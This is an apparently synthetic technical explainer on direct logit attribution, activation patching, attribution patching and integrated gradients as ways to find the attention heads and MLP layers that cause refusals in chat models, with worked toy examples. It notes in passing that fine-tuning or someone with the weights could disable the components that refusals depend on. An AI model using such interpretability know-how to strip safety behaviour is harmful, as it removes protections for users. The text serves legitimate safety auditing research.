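# Limits of attribution methods for finding the components that cause refusal in language models

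## Refusal inside a language model, and what it means for a part to cause it

Attribution methods score the parts of a neural network by how much each one contributes to a particular output. In safety research on language models, that output is often a refusal, a reply in which a chat model declines a request it was trained to treat as harmful or forbidden. The scores are meant to identify the few parts that cause refusals. Knowing those parts would help anyone who has to judge how easily refusals could fail.

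A part's score and its causal role can differ widely. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B, an open-weight chat model with about eight billion parameters, responds to politically sensitive prompts. One of the model's 1,152 attention heads supplies less than 1% of the direct push toward refusal at the output. Yet that head was the strongest candidate for triggering the refusal among the ten heads whose activity Frank swapped between prompts. Whether these findings conflict depends on what "contributes" and "causes" mean, and defining those words requires some account of how the model computes.

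### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

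Nearly all chat models are transformers, whose structure Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out in a few lines. Each token position holds a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a fixed encoding of the token. A stack of layers then changes the vector, and every layer does so by adding to it twice:

vector after attention = vector + attention output

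vector after the layer = vector after attention + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the original encoding plus everything the components have added at that position.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes weights that determine how much it reads from (or "attends to") the current position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed copy of that information to the residual stream at the current position. Labels such as L17.H17 give a head's layer and its number within that layer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies the encoding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the mixture of the two into a higher logit for "Prize". The neuron is in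 an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small network that processes each position separately.

After the last layer, a final normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size and rescales each entry by a learned weight. The model then computes each token's logit as the dot product of the result and a stored vector for that token. If the divisor is held fixed, these steps are linear, so each component's output adds a separate amount to every logit.

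A component that wrote at an earlier position has no such share in the next token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that its influence must pass through at least one attention head to reach another position. A forbidden name in the middle of a question can affect the first word of the reply only after some head has carried information about it to the end of the prompt.

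### Turning refusal into a number

Chat models open their refusals in few ways. Arditi and colleagues list "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" for the Qwen models of the time, and "I cannot" for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The refusal score relies on this habit. It is the logits of refusal-opening tokens minus the logits of answer-opening tokens, at the point where the reply begins. Versions differ. Frank averages over a fixed set of refusal tokens and subtracts the logit of the word with which the model starts its answer to a comparable harmless prompt, whereas Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compare a whole set of refusal tokens with a whole set of compliance tokens. (Arditi and colleagues also use the name "refusal score", but for a different measure: 1 if the full reply contains a stock phrase, 0 if not.)

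Heimersheim and Nanda favor logit differences over probabilities, which are easier to read, because components add to the residual stream and therefore to a logit difference. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the probability was before. They also warn of a false positive. The difference can grow because the logit being subtracted fell, so a change that only damages the model's ability to answer can look like a push toward refusal.

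A score from one prompt is hard to interpret, because any of the prompt's many properties could have affected it. Researchers therefore pair a harmful or sensitive prompt with a harmless one that differs from it as little as possible, such as a question about picking the lock on a neighbour's door and the same question about one's own. Subtracting one prompt's score from the other's isolates what depends on the difference but hides whatever the prompts share. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the person but misses those that establish that the answer is a country. Likewise, comparing the two lock questions will miss a component that is equally active on both, even if the model could not refuse without it.

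Two papers give evidence on how well the first token of a reply stands for the whole refusal. *SDialog* (2025) reports that in Llama-3 8B, "I" has an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests, while the most likely first token after harmless ones, "Here", has a probability of only 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested this proxy against sampled replies to questions about hazardous knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal token opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies; in Qwen3-8B, the figures were 94.4% and 0.8%.

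Those percentages somewhat overstate how well the proxy works, because Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases like "I cannot", which tend to start with the token being tested. Refusals were also rare in Qwen3-8B (375, against 28,969 other replies), so by their counts about two in five of the replies that opened with the refusal token were not refusals. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found a different problem in Llama-3.2-3B, where the log-probability of the opening "I can't" was low even for prompts that the model refused.

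Whether a reply is a refusal also depends on more than its first word. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals across many models, classifies 4% of replies as partial compliance, which a single opening token cannot represent. Sampling adds further uncertainty, since the score describes the probabilities at one step and the user sees only one sample. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refuse when the program always picks the most likely token, then sampled replies at a high temperature, which makes the token probabilities more even. On average, 91.9% of the replies were still refusals.

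The first-token proxy is least reliable for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four such models, including Qwen3-8B, and found that fixing the chain of thought removes much of the variation in whether the model refuses. For one prompt about identity theft, a distilled Llama model almost always complied when its reasoning began with trying to figure out how someone might do it, and never complied when it began by noting that someone was asking. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues found that the push toward refusal tokens stayed weak throughout the reasoning and jumped where the visible answer started. A score measured there can reflect an outcome that text hundreds of tokens earlier already determined. Arditi and colleagues call their first-token measure an efficient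 proxy and consider generating and judging the full reply the most accurate test.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Picture three points. A is an early attention head, B is a later component, and Y is the refusal score. One arrow runs from A to B, another from B to Y, and a third from A straight to Y. Suppose that A has the value 1 on the harmful prompt and 0 on its harmless partner, that B copies whatever value A has, and that

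Y = 0.1 × A + 2 × B.

On the harmful prompt Y is 2.1. Three interventions then give three different answers about A, following the definitions of McGrath and colleagues:

- Set A to 0 and let B respond. Y drops to 0, so A's total effect is 2.1.
- Set A to 0 but hold B at 1. Y drops to 2.0, so the direct effect is 0.1.
- Leave A at 1 but give B the value it would have had with A at 0. Y drops to 0.1, so the indirect effect is 2.0.

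A's direct effect is less than 5% of its total effect, yet this small system never refuses without A. So Frank's head is not paradoxical if most of its influence travels through later components. McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of pattern in a seven-billion-parameter model that was recalling facts. Altering early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones, while in the very last layers only the direct effect was substantial.

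In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because Y is a sum. If Y were the product A × B, all three effects would equal 1, so the direct and indirect effects would add up to twice the total. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that, with effects defined in this way, only linear models guarantee the sum. A transformer's final residual stream is also a sum, so if B stands for all the later components together, only the final normalisation prevents the effects from adding up to the total. Dividing the indirect effect among individual later components is more complicated, because they also affect one another.

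Arrows alone do not establish a total effect either. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a philosopher's example in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of the ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. In the notation above, this is Y = B − A, with B again copying A. The direct and indirect effects are both large but have opposite signs and cancel, so the total effect is zero.

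The vocabulary varies between papers. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied Judea Pearl's definitions to language models, changes the input and treats the component as a mediator between input and output. Its "indirect effect" is the part of the input change's effect that passes through the component. Mueller uses the term in the same way for the result of replacing a component's activation and rerunning the rest of the model. In McGrath and colleagues' terms, that result is the component's total effect.

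### Necessity, sufficiency and endpoints

Suppose two smoke detectors share one siren and one battery, and either detector can trip the siren. When smoke fills the corridor, removing one detector changes nothing because the other still works. With both in place and no other smoke, a lit match under either one sets off the siren. Each detector is therefore sufficient to set off the siren, given a working battery and siren, but not necessary. The battery is necessary because the siren can't sound without it, but it isn't sufficient because the siren stays silent until there is smoke.

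For a component of a language model, the corresponding tests move its activation across a matched pair. Write Y for the quantity under measurement and G for the gap between its values on the harmful and the harmless prompt. Then

necessity = (Y on the harmful prompt − Y on the harmful prompt with the component's harmless activation) / G

sufficiency = (Y on the harmless prompt with the component's harmful activation − Y on the harmless prompt) / G

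Frank reports both as percentages of such a gap, averaged over pairs. They are matters of degree, and as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, neither implies the other. If a later component needs two inputs at once (an AND gate), removing either one breaks the behaviour, but inserting only one has no effect. If one input is enough (an OR gate), removing only one has no effect, but inserting either one produces the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, where the inputs sum and each test recovers each input's share. It concludes that search methods that work by breaking the behaviour, as most current ones do, cannot fully recover OR gates.

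Researchers evaluate whole circuits, meaning sets of components and connections that together perform a task, in a similar way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency by the circuit's accuracy when it runs alone, and necessity by the accuracy that remains after the circuit is removed. But removing almost any part of a model does some harm, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) therefore uses a criterion called partial necessity, which requires that removing the circuit do significantly more damage than removing a random one.

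Each of these figures holds only for a stated endpoint, the quantity that stands in for Y. If removing a component lowers the refusal score from 6 to 4 on all harmful prompts, and the score on their harmless partners is 0, the component's necessity is one third when measured by the score. But it may well be zero when measured by the refusal rate of the generated replies, because a refusal opener is still by far the most likely. If the score had started at 1, the same drop of 2 would make the model answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures can give one contributor all the credit because it happened to cross the threshold, and can miss others that contributed as much.

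### Three questions about a component

*Which components write the refusal?* This question is about direct effects, which the siren illustrates in the example. Weng and colleagues tested 18 models before and after chat training and found that late MLP layers write most of the refusal signal specific to harmful prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart in attention output, especially in early layers. Training strengthened what the MLP layers write in all 18 models without making harmfulness systematically easier to read, so evidence that a model detects harm is weak evidence that it will refuse. Auditors need to know which components write the refusal if they want to monitor it as it forms or check what safety training changed.

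*Which components does the refusal depend on?* An auditor answers this by measuring necessity, because fine-tuning, compression or someone with access to the weights may disable a component, and the model would then lose the refusals that depend on it. A small direct effect doesn't rule this out, as in the case of head A, whose direct effect was 5%.

A component is *sufficient* for refusal if it could produce one by itself. When a model refuses harmless requests, such a component may be the cause. When a disguised request has avoided refusal, restoring the component's activity might bring the refusal back. A component can do well on this test and still look dispensable on the previous one, as either smoke detector would.

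## Direct logit attribution and the effects it leaves out

Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates which components directly produce the refusal. It takes the vector that each component adds to the residual stream at the last prompt position, where the model chooses the first token of its reply, and calculates how much that vector alone changes the refusal score. DLA scores every attention head and MLP layer from one run of the model, without altering any activations, so researchers often use it to pick candidates for slower experiments. Frank, for example, used it to screen every attention head in Qwen3-8B.

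### The formula

At the last prompt position, the final residual vector x is the encoding of the last token, e, plus the output of every component:

x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Let s be the measure of size by which the final normalisation divides x. (Some models also subtract the average entry first or add a constant at the end, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Each logit is a dot product and the refusal score is a difference between logits, so a single dot product gives the whole score. Take the average stored vector of the refusal-opening tokens, subtract the average for the answer-opening tokens, and multiply each entry by the normalisation's learned weight for it. This gives a direction, d, that points from answering toward refusing, and

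refusal score = x · d / s = (e · d + c₁ · d + c₂ · d + … + cₙ · d) / s

Each component has its own term in the sum, and that term is its DLA:

DLA of component i = cᵢ · d / s

Vectors with two entries are enough to show the arithmetic, though real models use thousands. Let d be (2, −1). Suppose the last token's encoding is (0, 3), a head adds (2, 0) and an MLP layer adds (5, −2). The sum is (7, 1), and its root mean square, which many recent models use as the measure of size, is 5. The refusal score is (2 × 7 − 1 × 1) / 5 = 2.6. The encoding contributes −0.6 of that, the head 0.8 and the MLP layer 2.4.

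These shares add up only because s keeps its value from the original run, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls a fixed-scale approximation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides each head's share further, by the position the head read from. It then sums the pieces within each stretch of the prompt to find how much that stretch contributed directly to the first token of the reply.

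For refusal, the usual quantity is a difference across a matched pair:

matched DLA = DLA on the harmful prompt − DLA on the harmless prompt

Under Frank's definition, the direct logit attributions of all components add up to the difference between the two prompts' refusal scores. Chat formats put the same tokens at the end of every prompt, so the encoding's contribution nearly cancels. A small amount remains because s differs slightly between the prompts.

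DLA percentages need more care than the scores themselves because many positive and negative contributions cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, scored individual neurons and slices of attention heads in a small model built like GPT-2. Over 115 predictions, a median of 53 components was enough to reach 90% of the net push toward the predicted token. Reaching 90% of the sum of absolute contributions took 23,971 components. Across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token typically totaled seven times the net push. At that ratio, a component that supplies 10% of the net push supplies only 0.7% of the absolute total. A claim that a head contributes "less than 1%" is therefore hard to interpret unless the total is also given.

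### From the logit lens to a sum over components

DLA grew out of the logit lens, which a pseudonymous LessWrong user introduced in 2020. The lens converts the residual stream after each layer into logits, the same way the model does after its last layer. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions often made sense by the middle layers and then approached the final prediction.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued against studying the residual stream itself, since it is only the sum of the components' outputs. They multiplied out the model's weights to connect each part of the sum to the logits. In a model with a single attention layer, this gives one path from the input token straight to the output and one path through each head. A second layer adds paths that run through one head and then another. Direct logit attribution keeps only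 the last step of each path, from a component to the logits, and ignores how the component got its input.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out for toy models with at most two layers, mostly without MLP layers, and left normalisation out of their main equations. The final sum holds for models of any depth, but in deeper models we can't assume that a component's direct effect on the output accounts for most of what it does.

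One reason is that early layers may write in a format that the output step can't use. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens produces no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but a version with a trained converter for each layer does. Oskin found something similar for individual connections by comparing what components in the middle of the model write with what the later components reading them respond to. The correlation was −0.02, no better than chance, when Oskin described the writing in terms of output tokens, and 0.28 in the reading layer's own coordinates. A component's output can therefore affect the rest of the model even if it looks like noise when projected onto refusal tokens.

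### What the score omits

In *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024), a short derivation separates the two kinds of influence. If a head writes a, and R(a) stands for everything that later layers then add, the logits are

logits = W(a + R(a)) = W·a + W·R(a)

where W converts the residual stream into logits and normalisation is left aside. The first term is the head's direct effect. Wendler labels the second its indirect effect, though strictly only part of it qualifies: later layers would add something even if the head had written nothing, so the indirect effect is W·R(a) − W·R(0). DLA contains none of it. A component can influence what later layers add in three ways, and it also affects the final normalisation.

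A later head may copy an earlier component's signal. For example, if an early head writes a vector that marks a request as dangerous, and a late head reads that vector and turns it into a push toward "I can't", direct logit attribution credits the late head. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition and treat the two heads as a single "virtual" head. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads, but 9,504 ways to pair a head with one in a later layer. In the two-layer model they examined, removing all such paths made little difference, but they suspected that the paths matter more in larger models.

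The component can also change where a later head attends. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it could read from, and both come from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which continue repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again. An induction head finds the place where the previous token was "Mr" and copies what stands there, "Dursley". It can do this only because a head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it. The mark at "Dursley" encodes "Mr", so it does nothing by itself to promote "Dursley", and it sits at the wrong position to have a direct effect anyway. Without it the induction head wouldn't know where to look. DLA takes the attention weights as given and credits the induction head. (Gradient-based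 scores may miss the earlier head as well, if the later one's attention is already close to its maximum.)

MLP layers raise a different problem because they aren't linear. For example, a neuron might fire only when its input exceeds 1, with two heads each supplying 0.6. The combined input of 1.2 makes it fire, and removing either head stops it. DLA attributes the neuron's whole push toward refusal to its MLP layer and none of it to the heads, though the neuron needs both. Elhage and colleagues' expansion into paths doesn't help here, since it can't pass through a neuron's nonlinearity. This is a serious gap for refusal. If late MLP layers write most of the refusal signal, as Weng and colleagues found, then much of what safety auditors want to know is what drives those layers.

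Finally, DLA leaves out the component's effect on s. In the two-entry example above, the MLP layer has a DLA of 2.4, so removing it should leave a refusal score of 0.2. But the remaining vector, (2, 3), has a root mean square of about 2.55 instead of 5, so the score is actually (2 × 2 − 3) / 2.55, or about 0.39. The MLP layer had been adding to the score directly while also increasing s, which reduced the other components' contributions. A component that writes at right angles to d has a DLA of zero, yet if its output doubles s, it halves the refusal score. Changing s can't turn a positive score negative, since s divides every term equally, but it does change how likely a refusal is.

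Oskin tested how well the sum of direct contributions predicts the effect of removing components. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 highest contributors lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the amount the sum implied. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, in which the remaining components change what they compute. Removal also shrinks the residual stream, which can inflate all the logits together. In GPT-2, the ratio of actual to predicted damage was negative when measured with raw logits. Oskin therefore prefers the margin, which is the predicted token's logit minus that of its strongest rival. A refusal score is already a difference, so shifts common to all tokens cancel, but the score still grows when the residual stream shrinks.

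Leaving out indirect effects can be a deliberate choice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weights into small parts and maps the connections between them, argues that direct effects give the clearest picture of what each part does. An ordinary derivative would mix direct and indirect effects, so the method blocks the routes that run through other parts. This makes sense for a map of connections, because a reader can recover an indirect effect by following several connections in a row. A DLA ranking contains only the connections that end at the output, so a reader can't recover indirect effects from it this way.

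### A gate and four amplifiers

A small example shows how much these omissions can matter. Let g be the state of an upstream gate, with g = 1 on a harmful prompt and g = 0 on its harmless match. The gate pushes weakly toward refusal by itself. Four later components, the amplifiers, read g, and each writes 1.2g. Everything else in the model favours answering by 2:

refusal score = −2 + 0.05g + 1.2g + 1.2g + 1.2g + 1.2g

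The score is −2 on the harmless prompt, which the model answers, and −2 + 0.05 + 4.8 = 2.85 on the harmful prompt, which it refuses. The difference between the two scores is 4.85. The gate has a matched DLA of 0.05, about 1% of that difference, and each of the four amplifiers has a matched DLA of 1.2, about 25%, so the gate ranks last among the five components.

We now intervene on the harmful prompt. For the last column, we assume that only two tokens can start the reply, one for a refusal and one for an answer, so softmax turns the score directly into a probability.

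| Intervention | Refusal score | Probability of refusal opener |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 95% |
| Remove the gate, hold the amplifiers at their original outputs | 2.80 | 94% |
| Remove the gate, let the amplifiers respond | −2.00 | 12% |
| Remove one amplifier | 1.65 | 84% |
| Remove two amplifiers | 0.45 | 61% |
| Remove three amplifiers | −0.75 | 32% |

Removing the gate while holding the amplifiers fixed lowers the score by 0.05, which matches the gate's direct logit attribution (DLA). When the amplifiers are allowed to respond, they turn off too, and the model answers. The gate's total effect is 4.85, the whole gap, and 4.8 of that is indirect. If any one amplifier is removed instead, the model still refuses by a wide margin. An auditor who removed components in order of DLA would have to remove three before the model answered, and none of them would be the gate.

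The five DLA scores, 0.05 for the gate and 1.2 for each of the four amplifiers, add up to exactly 4.85, so they are true shares of the refusal score. The total effects, 4.85 for the gate and 1.2 for each amplifier, add up to 9.65, nearly twice the refusal score. This is because the amplifiers' 4.8 is counted twice, once for them and once for the gate that caused it. No single list of numbers can both divide up the refusal score and give the effect of removing each component.

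The numbers are invented, and the example is simpler than a real model in at least two ways. In a real model, a refusal may not depend on a single gate, and other components may compensate for a missing one. The example also shows why the matched pair is useful. A ranking of raw contributions on the harmful prompt alone would put the constant −2 first, although it has nothing to do with whether the request is harmful.

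### High scores on every prompt

Constant contributions can also produce the reverse error, a high score for a component that has little to do with the behaviour under study. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found a clear case with a method called UNPACK. It starts from each component's DLA and passes that credit back to the earlier components that supplied its inputs, including those that affected where a head attended or how strongly a neuron fired. It repeats this step until it reaches the prompt. UNPACK traces many of the routes that DLA omits, but it is still observational, because it keeps attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the original run and never changes anything in the model to see what happens.

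This kind of attribution is still useful. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each component feeds later attention or MLP layers, then cut those connections and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Within a layer, the rankings by strength and by damage agreed well, with average correlations of 0.72 to 0.96.

The problem appeared on a task with a known circuit, in which GPT-2 small should continue "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Earlier intervention experiments had identified 26 attention heads that do this. Some detect that a name occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Chen and colleagues traced credit back from the copying heads on 100 prompts and looked for the suppressing heads, which the earlier experiments had shown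 to influence the copying heads. The highest-ranked suppressing head had a median rank of 4 when layer-0 heads (those in the model's first layer) were excluded, and 15 when they were included.

To find out why, they built a matched control for each prompt, with the same template but no repeated name, so that there was nothing to detect or suppress. Then they repeated the tracing and compared each head's share of the credit:

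| Traced back from | Head | Known role | Share on the task | Share on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | L0.H8 | none | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| Copying heads | L8.H6 | suppresses the repeated name | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Suppressing heads | L0.H11 | none | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Suppressing heads | L3.H0 | detects the repetition | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Suppressing heads | L5.H5 | detects the repetition | 3.0% | 0.3% |

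L8.H6 loses more than half its credit on the control prompts, which remove the task, while L0.H8 loses none. L8.H6 therefore seems more important to the task, even though L0.H8 looks about nine times as important on the task prompts alone. How often heads appeared in the tracing followed the same pattern. Heads from the known circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls in layers 2 to 6, and about 15 points less often in layers 7 and 8, while layer-0 components barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer 0 acts like a bias term, adding a constant to every prediction whatever the prompt.

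The task may still need a component whose score is similar on the task and the controls. One of the layer-0 heads, L0.H1, detects repeated names in the known circuit. Its share among the inputs to the copying heads was 13.1% on the task and 16.7% on the controls, so subtracting the control share from the task share would discard it. The comparison finds components whose contribution changes with the task, and it can miss others that the task depends on. It also requires a suitable control. Chen and colleagues had none for a second task, which involved comparing years, so they couldn't make the same diagnosis there. In studies of refusal, matched pairs provide the control.

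Plain DLA can also overrate a component when later layers erase its output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer read the output of a first-layer head and wrote in the opposite direction, together erasing about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, most of the erasure stopped. DLA gives the first-layer head full credit for its original output and gives the erasing heads a negative score for erasing it, so neither score measures the first-layer head's net effect on the prediction. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of its apparent contribution to the logits.

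### The choice of target tokens

Janiak and colleagues found their most misleading cases by looking for tokens whose stored vectors lined up with the output of the erased head, then writing prompts that made the model predict those tokens. One prompt ended "either on the top or on the", and the model predicted "bottom". The head's DLA score favoured "bottom" over "top", but the score hardly changed when they fed the head 300 samples of unrelated text. The head's output was much the same whatever the text, and it happened to line up with the vector for "bottom".

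Refusal scores depend on the same kind of choice, since d is built from whichever tokens the researcher selects. Suppose that three components differ across a matched pair as follows:

| Component | Change in "I" | Change in "Sorry" | Change in "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | +0.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | −1.8 |

If the score is "I" minus "Here", the contributions are 2.0 for P, 0.5 for Q and 1.8 for R, so P ranks first. If it is "Sorry" minus "Here", they are 0, 2.5 and 1.8, and Q ranks first. If the researcher averages "I" and "Sorry" before subtracting "Here", they are 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8, and R ranks first even though it promotes neither refusal word. Each ranking is correct for its own target. A component that ranks first under only one target may be specific to one word, and "I" can begin an answer as easily as a refusal.

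The choice between a raw logit and a logit difference can matter even more. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, but this level is meaningless because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP, a method that distributes a chosen output number over the words of the prompt, to these raw logits. The total credit was negative on 99.5% of examples, which inverted the scores. They then tested whether deleting the highest-scoring words first hurt the prediction more than deleting the lowest-scoring words first. AttnLRP passed this test on 6% of examples with raw logits and on 99% after they subtracted the vocabulary's average logit. A refusal score avoids this problem because it is already a difference.

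Even with a fixed rule for choosing tokens, the top-ranked heads can change with the sample of prompts. In Frank's version of the refusal score, the answer word varies from pair to pair, and d varies with it. When Frank redrew the set of Qwen3-8B prompt pairs 2,000 times, the overlap between top-ten lists was 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical, or about eight shared heads out of ten.

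## Gradient-based attribution and its measured errors

The gate in the last example had a DLA of 0.05 and a total effect of 4.85. Activation patching would reveal this difference. It swaps a component's activation on the harmful prompt for its value on the harmless one, reruns the rest of the model and records how far the refusal score falls. Every component needs its own run, which is manageable for the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B but not for the neurons of a large model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. This total counts each neuron once per position, because a neuron can matter at one position and not at another and so must be tested at each.

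Attribution patching estimates all of these results from three passes through the model. It includes indirect effects, which DLA leaves out, so it can find a gate. However, it approximates the refusal score as a linear function of each component's output, and much of what a transformer computes is nonlinear.

### A straight-line estimate

Write a for a component's activation on the harmful prompt and a′ for its activation on the harmless one. Let Y(a) be the refusal score on the harmful prompt when the component has activation a and everything after it responds. Activation patching measures

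true loss = Y(a) − Y(a′)

For a small enough change, a straight line approximates any smooth function. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

Y(a′) ≈ Y(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇Y(a)

Here ∇Y(a) is the gradient, a list of slopes that give the change in the refusal score per unit change in each entry of a. Rearranging gives

attribution patching score = (a − a′) · ∇Y(a)

One forward pass on each prompt gives the two activations. A single backward pass from the refusal score uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for every component. The method therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

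The chain rule sums the effects along every route from a component to the output, so the gradient includes indirect effects. In the gate example, the refusal score rises by 0.05 per unit of g directly and by 1.2 through each of the four amplifiers, so the slope is 4.85. Since g goes from 1 to 0, the gate's score is also 4.85, which equals its total effect, and the gate ranks first. Attribution patching can also score components at earlier token positions, which have no direct effect.

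The estimate was exact there because the amplifiers responded to the gate in a straight line. Suppose that each one behaves more like a switch and writes

1.2 × sigmoid(10g − 5)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At g = 1 the sigmoid is 0.993, and at g = 0 it is 0.007, so the model behaves almost as before. The refusal score is 2.82 on the harmful prompt and −1.97 on the harmless one, and removing the gate costs 4.79. But the sigmoid's slope at g = 1 is only 0.0066, so the gradient is

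0.05 + 4 × 1.2 × 10 × 0.0066 ≈ 0.37

| Method | Gate | Each amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| Matched DLA | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| Attribution patching | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| Activation patching | 4.79 | 1.18 |

Attribution patching raises the gate's estimated effect from 1% of its true effect to 8%, but the gate still ranks last. Taking the gradient on the harmless prompt gives the same estimate, 0.37, because the sigmoid is just as flat at g = 0. In effect, the method estimates the result of closing the gate very slightly, and a slightly closed gate still triggers all four amplifiers.

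Attention contains switches of this kind. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one position's key changes, the attention weight on that position is a sigmoid of the product of query and key. A head that puts 99% of its attention on one position is on the flat part of that curve, where the gradient is close to zero.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for such failures in Pythia, a family of open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one of their prompt pairs, one prompt asks which country Barcelona is in and the other asks the same about Beijing. They compared each component's true rank, from activation patching, with its estimated rank. Attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, but it also produced false negatives, which they traced to two causes.

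Many of the worst misses were queries and keys in saturated attention. The repair recalculates the attention weights exactly after swapping a query or key, and uses the gradient only from that point on. It takes less computation than two extra forward passes and removed many of the misses. However, it corrects only the scores of queries and keys. If a gate writes to the residual stream several layers before the amplifiers read it, its score still comes from an ordinary gradient that passes back through the amplifiers' saturated attention. The repaired method could then rank the amplifiers' queries high and the gate low.

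The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 1.00 to the refusal score directly, and a later layer subtracts 0.90 in response, for a total effect of 0.10. If curvature makes the gradient overstate the later layer's response by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, so a modest effect looks like almost none.

GradDrop addresses this by running the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. It divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model, the component above would score 0 when GradDrop blocks its own layer, 1.00 when it blocks the layer that responds, and 0.01 for each of the other ten. These sum to 1.10, which divided by 11 gives 0.10. This equals the true effect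 only by coincidence, but the component's score is no longer close to zero.

To check whether cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio far above 1 means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. For the three largest misses that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The two high ratios fit the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel, so if cancellation hid it, two of its indirect effects must have offset each other.

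Averaging over many prompt pairs made GradDrop less useful, because a component whose effects cancel on one prompt is often detected on another. The corrected method, AtP*, provides a statistical bound on how large the effect of any component it still misses could be.

Kramár and colleagues worried more about false negatives than false positives, since a researcher can patch the top-ranked components one by one and discard those that don't matter. For the same reason, they judged the method by its rankings. They didn't measure how close the scores come to the true effects. An auditor would need to know that before reading "0.37" as a small effect.

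### Better slopes at a price

Integrated gradients deals with curvature by measuring the slope at several points between the two activations:

integrated gradients score = (a − a′) · (average of ∇Y on the straight line from a′ to a)

Adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change, so with enough steps the score equals the activation patching result. In the sigmoid example, ten evenly spaced steps ending at g = 1 give 4.78, and the true value is 4.79. Two steps, at g = 0.5 and g = 1, give 6.21 because the slope at g = 0.5 is 12.05.

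The method requires a lot of computation because every component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. A faster version moves all components along their paths together and needs only one backward pass per step. However, each component's score then includes the effects of changing all the others, so it no longer estimates the result of activation patching on that component alone.

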